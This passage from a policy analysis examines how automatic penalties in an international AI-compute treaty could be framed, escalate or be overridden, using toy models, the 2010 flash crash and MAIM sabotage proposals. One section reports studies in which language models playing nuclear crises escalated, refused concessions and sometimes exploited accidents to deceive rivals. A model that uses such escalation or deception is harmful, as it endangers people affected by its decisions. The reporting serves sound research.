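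Ansari argues that hardware for an AI agreement should be designed to be tamper-evident, meaning that it reveals interference, because no chip can be expected to withstand every attack by a state. IAEA inspectors work to the same standard. But a broken seal does not show who broke it, and an automatic penalty for broken seals would give a rival an easy way to frame the owner. Sending an inspector would be a safer response.

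### Inspection before the penalty

As the Niger documents show, inspection is the best protection against framing because it lets people compare a suspicious item with evidence that the forger did not control. The nuclear test-ban treaty takes this approach. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that the treaty would allow on-site inspections to investigate events that remote sensors detect, although it is not on track to enter into force.

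Inspectors can also express doubt in their findings. American officials who assess treaty compliance use terms such as "likely violation" when the evidence is unclear (Foreign Service Journal, 2009). An AI agreement could attach a different response to each level of confidence. For a likely violation, members might briefly pause the suspected run but impose sanctions only after a firmer finding. They could reverse the pause and pay compensation for it. The pause would also keep a large cluster from breaking a low cap before inspectors arrived. However, a forger would still benefit from making a competitor lose a few days of work.

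### Punishing forgery

A penalty for forgery works only if the members can identify the forger. Unlike an alarm at a data centre, false evidence or an attack on the trigger could come from any country. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only an unreliable signal of which one attacked. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, it draws suspicion away from the others, who then have less to fear and become more aggressive too. So if the members of an AI agreement habitually blamed China for intrusions, other states could tamper with the trigger at less risk.

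In the model, the defender does better by committing to a retaliation policy in advance, but not by promising to retaliate more after every clue. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three authors, concludes that a state should retaliate hard when an attack's origin is clear and hold back when it is not. For forgery, this favours a severe penalty that the members fix beforehand and impose only after investigators have traced the false evidence. An automatic penalty would be a poor choice because a forger could plant clues that pointed to someone else.

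The rule should also distinguish forging evidence from passing it on. The United States gave the Niger documents to the IAEA with a warning about their reliability. If it had faced a penalty for handing over papers that proved false, it might have withheld them, and the inspectors could not have examined them.

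## Escalation between automatic systems, and ways to stop it

An automatic penalty against one state may trigger that state's own automatic penalties. Suppose a faulty sensor stops the renewal of some Chinese chip licences. This triggers a Chinese law that restricts mineral exports to the United States, and the restrictions trigger an American law that imposes tariffs. The penalties escalate even though nobody has exceeded the AI cap, because each system classifies the other's response as a new offence.

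### When an exchange of penalties dies out

Suppose that the faulty sensor costs China 1 unit and that each state's system returns 0.8 of whatever damage it suffers. The United States loses 0.8, China loses another 0.64, and so on. The losses shrink at each step, and their total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5.

The false alarm does five times the damage it would have done alone. If each state instead returns 1.1 times the damage it suffers, the losses are 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 and so on. China's loss grows by 21% each round, where a round is one response from each side. The exchange continues until somebody stops it or nothing is left to damage.

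The two rates need not be equal. If the state that suffers first returns a share r and the other returns s, each round multiplies the first state's loss by rs. The total damage to both is

(1 + r) ÷ (1 − rs),

as long as rs is below 1. If rs is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A restrained state can therefore offset an aggressive one. With r = 1.25 and s = 0.7, rs is 0.875 and the exchange dies out, although the total reaches 18 times the first loss.

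States may also misjudge the damage. If each state means to return 0.8 times its losses but overestimates them by 30%, it returns 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times its actual losses, and the exchange grows even though both intended restraint.

Governments can get into such exchanges without automation. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods three times in about a week, and China matched each increase, until the US rate reached 145% and the Chinese rate 125%. Beijing then said it would ignore any further increases, and in May the two governments agreed to cancel or suspend most of them. If two tariff laws had matched each other's increases automatically, with no built-in limit, the rates would have kept rising.

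A treaty could stop escalation between automatic systems by stating that a penalty under its rules is not itself a breach, and by forbidding members' own systems from responding to one. But a state that thought a false alarm had triggered the penalty might still see it as an attack and retaliate manually.

Military systems could escalate in a similar way. Erskine and Miller mention that underwater or aerial vehicles operating without human control might react to one another until they start a conflict nobody intended.

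Alarms can also spread between systems on the same side. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review* describes a case from the Cuban missile crisis. A bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, which set off alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake. An officer recognised the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

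### The race to commit first

Escalation can also begin before any alarm, while states are still deciding what to threaten. Suppose the United States wants a cap that lets it own twice as many AI chips as China, and China wants equal numbers. Each could build a penalty system that accepts only its own terms, then show the other that nobody can change it. The first to do this forces the other to give way or suffer the penalty, so both have a reason to hurry. If both commit before either learns what the other has done, both penalties start.

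In a commitment race, each state tries to commit before the other does. Herman Kahn's two doomsday machines, each with its own criminal code for the other side, were an early example. The risk of a collision, in which both states commit without knowing that the other has, depends on how fast news travels. Suppose each state commits at a random moment within 30 days, and takes three days to learn of the other's commitment and confirm it. The chance of a collision is then 1 − (1 − 3/30)², or 19%. If the states hurry and both commit within ten days, the chance rises to 51%.

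A notice period would help. If no commitment took effect until 60 days after its announcement, the states would discover a conflict between their commitments while they could still withdraw. But a rival would also learn how long it had to disable the system.

A state can have a strong motive to strike first. In the version of the earlier game where a mutual cap was worthwhile, a state gained 4 units from its own breach and lost 6 from the other's. The table shows what happens if state A gets its device first.

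| Who has a working device | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −2 |
| Only A | 3.85 | −6.5 |
| Both | −0.65 | −0.65 |

When only A has a device, B has to comply while A cheats freely. B ends up 4.5 units worse off than if neither state had a device, so it would spend up to that much on sabotage to keep A's device from starting. But both states do better when both have devices than when neither does. They should therefore switch the devices on at the same moment, or in small matched batches, as with the chip locks that Petrie and colleagues proposed.

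Fear of a first strike can also lead states to shorten their response times. According to the *Introduction*, governments that expect an attack on their nuclear forces may decide to launch on warning or let commanders in the field launch without further orders. A rival then has more reason to fear a mistaken launch, and may shorten its response times too.

### Sabotage of a rival that can hit back

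Some strategists would enforce limits on AI without waiting for a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to giving its owner dominance through superintelligence, and that this threat could deter such projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States could secretly spoil a training run, attack a data centre's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

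Officials would decide on each attack under MAIM, so it is not automatic, but it raises the same danger of escalation because the target can hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They argue that a state would attack a project because it feared the result, and that the attack would succeed if the project stopped, whether or not anyone could trace the attack.

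This makes the first attack credible, as denial generally is, but the victim may still attack the saboteur's data centres in return and begin an exchange of attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison is not very reassuring, because another war followed the June 2025 bombing within eight months, and China could do far more damage in return than Iran could.

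Hendrycks and Khoja also answer an objection from Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues, who pointed out that a state loses about as much by abandoning a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Any threat to deny a state its project has this weakness unless it adds a further penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. Rivals could also aim their threats at the most dangerous methods, such as handing all AI research to AI systems, and so push the state towards safer ones.

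David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty, argues that such automated research might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years. If Abecassis is right, states would have to attack early on weak evidence or automate the sabotage, and either would make an unjustified attack more likely.

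The evidence might be weak in any case. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states cannot observe one another's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say it does so in any race to superintelligence. That is a fair reason to prefer MAIM to having no plan, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a treaty with inspectors.

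Sabotage may also be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja list this among the objections raised by Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Tracing hardly matters if the purpose is only to stop a project, but it matters a great deal once a victim wants revenge, because a wrong guess would bring a third state into the exchange.

Another approach is to make attacks less damaging. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter conflict over AI by making the whole industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also recommends resilience, along with mutual restraint, instead of threats of preventive war. In the model above, protection that halved the damage from every blow would reduce rates of 1.1 to 0.55,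 and the exchange would die out.

Horowitz makes the related argument that the more confident a state is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack and could retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed.

But resilience conflicts with MAIM, under which states should not protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals cannot stop them. A state with a well-protected cluster could ignore the threat of sabotage. States could compromise by protecting power grids, hospitals and ordinary computing services while leaving the largest training clusters exposed. This would be practical only if those clusters did not also run the services.

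### The flash crash and the halts that followed

Stock traders have more experience than governments with automatic systems that react to one another. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators published a joint report on the episode that September.

The US regulators' report "Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010" found that a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased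 their combined holdings by only about 200.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, eventually pleaded guilty to spoofing the market with orders he meant to cancel. American authorities said his trading had contributed to the crash, though economists disagree about how much.

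Regulators soon introduced five-minute halts for any large company's shares if their price moved by 10% within five minutes, and later replaced these halts with limits on how far a price could move. They also revised the market-wide halts, so that trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the market reached the first threshold on four days but never the second.

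In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling. An AI agreement with restrictions that took effect at a known threshold could have the same problem. If all chip exports stopped once tensions reached a certain level, a state that expected this to happen soon would buy as many chips as it could.

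Halts are easier to impose on a market than on governments, because an exchange can stop all trading on its own system and cancel trades afterwards. Two rival states have no common operator unless they create one, for example by running both penalty systems through a treaty body that could pause them together.

### War games played by language models

If governments let language models choose their responses, the share of damage each government returns will depend on how the models behave. Researchers have studied this behavior mainly in imaginary military crises.

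The largest recent study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a model may respond differently to the same situation. The researchers used 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, including 76 about crises. They varied the country and sometimes the wording, and put every question to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crises, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Recommendations to use them stayed below 2%.

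On average, a model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of the questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States.

Inconsistency makes escalation harder to predict. Suppose a system usually returns half the damage it suffers, but one time in four returns three times the damage. On average, it returns 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.125 times the damage it suffers. Between two such systems, most exchanges would die out, but a few would grow so large that the average damage would grow without limit. Someone who tested the system four times would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing only mild responses.

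Jensen and his colleagues acknowledge the benchmark's limits. The models picked from a fixed list and never had to deal with an opponent's reply. There were no human answers for comparison, and some differences between countries may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models play one another. In each round, every player either attacked or did nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes for each player from best to worst: attacking a passive rival, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while a rival attacked. Four models each played 20 games of every version.

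| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players who do not know how long the game will last | 65% |
| The same, but with three players | 81.3% |
| Two players who know that it will last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send each other messages | 42.5% |

Nearly all the attacks in the basic version came in the first round, before the players knew anything about each other. Many players said they attacked because they feared the other would strike first. Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states. The instructions also made a successful first strike the best possible outcome, and a government might not see it that way.

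*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat milder results. The study compared six models with groups of students in four exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. All the models chose harsher actions in the second round of the exercises that had one. They also agreed with the students less often, on 16% to 33% of choices, compared with 25% to 54% in the first round. The models still explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, so an official who read only the explanations might miss the shift to harsher actions. The students' choices also became harsher, which suggests that the scenarios account for part of the change.

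*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the study closest to a contest between two automatic systems. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

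Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's choice with a harsher one and told only that player. At least one accident occurred in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times after an accident worsened an already extreme choice. Some players tried to take advantage of their own accidents. One wrote that its rival might think the accidental move was part of a deliberate strategy, which would provide cover for the next move.

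Deadlines also changed behaviour. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75%.

Twenty-one games are a small sample, and the scenarios with deadlines differed from the rest in other ways too. Payne's claim that credible threats on both sides speed up conflict has even less support. When Claude played a copy of itself, both sides were highly credible and the game ended after seven turns, but two copies of GPT-5.2, also highly credible, played all 40 turns.

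Designers may be able to restrain automatic systems. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that researchers in 2025 reduced escalation in a 14-day war game with two simple changes, though they tested only one small model. They deliberately chose a model without safety training, which they expected to escalate more often.

In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, all five AI models tested tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the experiment and considers two states that sign an arms agreement but each rely on their own AI model for decisions. Nobody can yet verify that such a model will not make a catastrophic choice. This is another reason to fix the size of each penalty in the treaty rather than let a model choose it.

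### Slower, smaller and shorter penalties

Delay gives people time to intervene, although it does not change how much of the damage each side returns. Suppose each side retaliates once per round and inflicts 1.1 times the damage it has just suffered. If a round takes a minute, the loss would in theory grow more than 90,000-fold in an hour. If a round takes 30 days, the loss grows about tenfold in a year, and governments have a dozen chances to stop it. Under a low cap, the members could still pause a suspected run at once and delay only the sanctions.

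A treaty could also limit the size of each response. If no state could return more than half the damage it suffered, the total damage would be at most twice the first loss. Letting some offences pass would also help. If both systems return 1.1 times the damage they suffer but ignore one offence in three at random, they return 0.73 times the damage on average. The expected total then falls to 3.75 times the first loss, although the threat deters less well.

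Small steps give each side more places to stop, but also more occasions to respond. A ceiling on the total penalty would end the exchange even if both sides kept responding up to the limit.

Expiry dates work better for penalties than for agreements. A penalty with a fixed end limits the damage from a false alarm. But if everyone knows when an agreement will end, each state may expect the other to cheat just before that date, and so cheat earlier. In Chupilkin's game, a known end led to an attack every time. States could avoid a known end date by renewing early, for example by extending a five-year agreement whenever it had three years left.

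They could also require both governments to renew the automatic system's authority every 90 days. This would force them to keep checking whether it still worked as intended. But if the authority lapsed during a crisis, the threat would disappear when the members most needed it.

Hotlines let governments explain a false alarm before the other side responds. Messages reduced the number of attacks in Chupilkin's game, even though they were not binding. But anyone can claim that a hostile act was an accident, and the players in Payne's simulation sometimes saw an advantage in letting a rival misunderstand an accident. A government would be more convincing if it suspended the penalty during talks and shared the sensor records.

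Officials would also need to know when to call another government. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when national authorities should raise an AI incident with other countries. Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which governments would share information about military systems that use machine learning.

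### Whether an override brings back the doubt

An override can stop an exchange completely, but it seems to defeat the purpose of automation, because a violator that knows someone can cancel the penalty may hope they will.

How much this matters depends on how often reviewers cancel penalties that should go ahead. In the original game, the chance of punishment was 0.9 after a breach and 0.05 without one. The difference of 0.85 was more than twice the 0.4 needed to deter a breach.

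Suppose that reviewers now wrongly stop 30% of just penalties and catch 80% of false alarms. The chances become:

- after a breach: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- without a breach: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

The difference is 0.62, so the threat still deters. If the reviewers stopped 60% of just penalties, the difference would be 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35 and the violator would cheat. The threat deters only if they stop less than about 54% of just penalties.

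The override also makes the cap more attractive to states that comply. In the mutual version of the game, these reviewers would reduce each state's average loss to false alarms from 0.65 units to 0.13.

A harsher penalty would leave more room for error. If the violator lost 20 units instead of 10, the required difference would be only 0.2, and the threat would still deter violations even if reviewers stopped 60% of just penalties. But reviewers might well be more reluctant to allow such a penalty.

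The violator has to guess how the reviewers will behave, probably from their record. If they spared a powerful state in an early case for political reasons, later violators would expect the same treatment. Reviewers may also perform worse in a crisis. The *Introduction* notes that people under severe time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts and make poorer decisions.

### Who should hold the override

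Giving the override to the enforcing government would bring back the original problem. The alternatives have weaknesses of their own.

| Who can stop the penalty | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcing government | It can act within minutes | It shares the cost of the penalty, so it may never let one through |
| The accused government | It knows most about its own data centres | It would stop every penalty |
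| Both governments together | Neither can act alone | They can bargain away a deserved penalty |
| A majority of the other members | They usually have less at stake | They may need days to meet, and allies may protect each other |
| Technical reviewers appointed in advance | They can check the evidence quickly | They need access to the site, and governments may put pressure on them |

The members could separate the power to pause a penalty from the power to cancel it. Either government could pause the penalty for 72 hours, once per alarm. The suspected training run would have to stop for the same period, so the accused state could not finish it during the pause. Technical reviewers could then cancel the penalty, but only if they found the alarm was false. If they did not reach a finding in time, the penalty would resume.

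This would give the reviewers no power to show mercy, so there would be less reason to lobby them. But a correctly imposed penalty might still risk starting a war or shutting down a hospital. For such cases, the treaty could let a large majority of members suspend the penalty for a fixed time. The Iran snapback was stricter, because a single veto could block a reprieve.

### When both sides would rather renegotiate

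As Schelling noted, both states may want to undo the commitment after a breach. In the original game, cancelling the penalty would save them a combined 13 units.

Suppose the violator offers the enforcer 1 unit to cancel the penalty. The enforcer ends up with −1 instead of −5, and the violator with 3 instead of −6. Both gain from the deal, but the violator also does better than the 0 it would have received by complying, so it will cheat if it expects such a deal.

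A treaty could forbid deals, but the ban would be hard to enforce if Washington and Beijing both wanted a deal. A minimum settlement might work better, provided it was mild enough for the violator to prefer it to the full penalty and harsh enough to keep the breach unprofitable. With the original device, a loss of 5 units would be just enough, since (0.9 − 0.05) × 5 = 4.25, slightly more than the gain of 4. With the reviewers described above, the loss would have to be about 6.5 units. Such a settlement might require the violator to delete the forbidden model and put some of its chips into monitored storage.

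The enforcer should not receive the payment. If it did, it would profit from alarms, including false ones, and have a reason to cause them. Deleting a model or storing chips avoids this because the violator loses something that the enforcer does not gain.

Sometimes the members will have a good reason to renegotiate, for instance if the cap turns out to forbid harmless medical research. They could then change the rule for future training runs but keep the penalty for past breaches. Otherwise a violator could escape the penalty by persuading the others that the rule it broke was a bad one.
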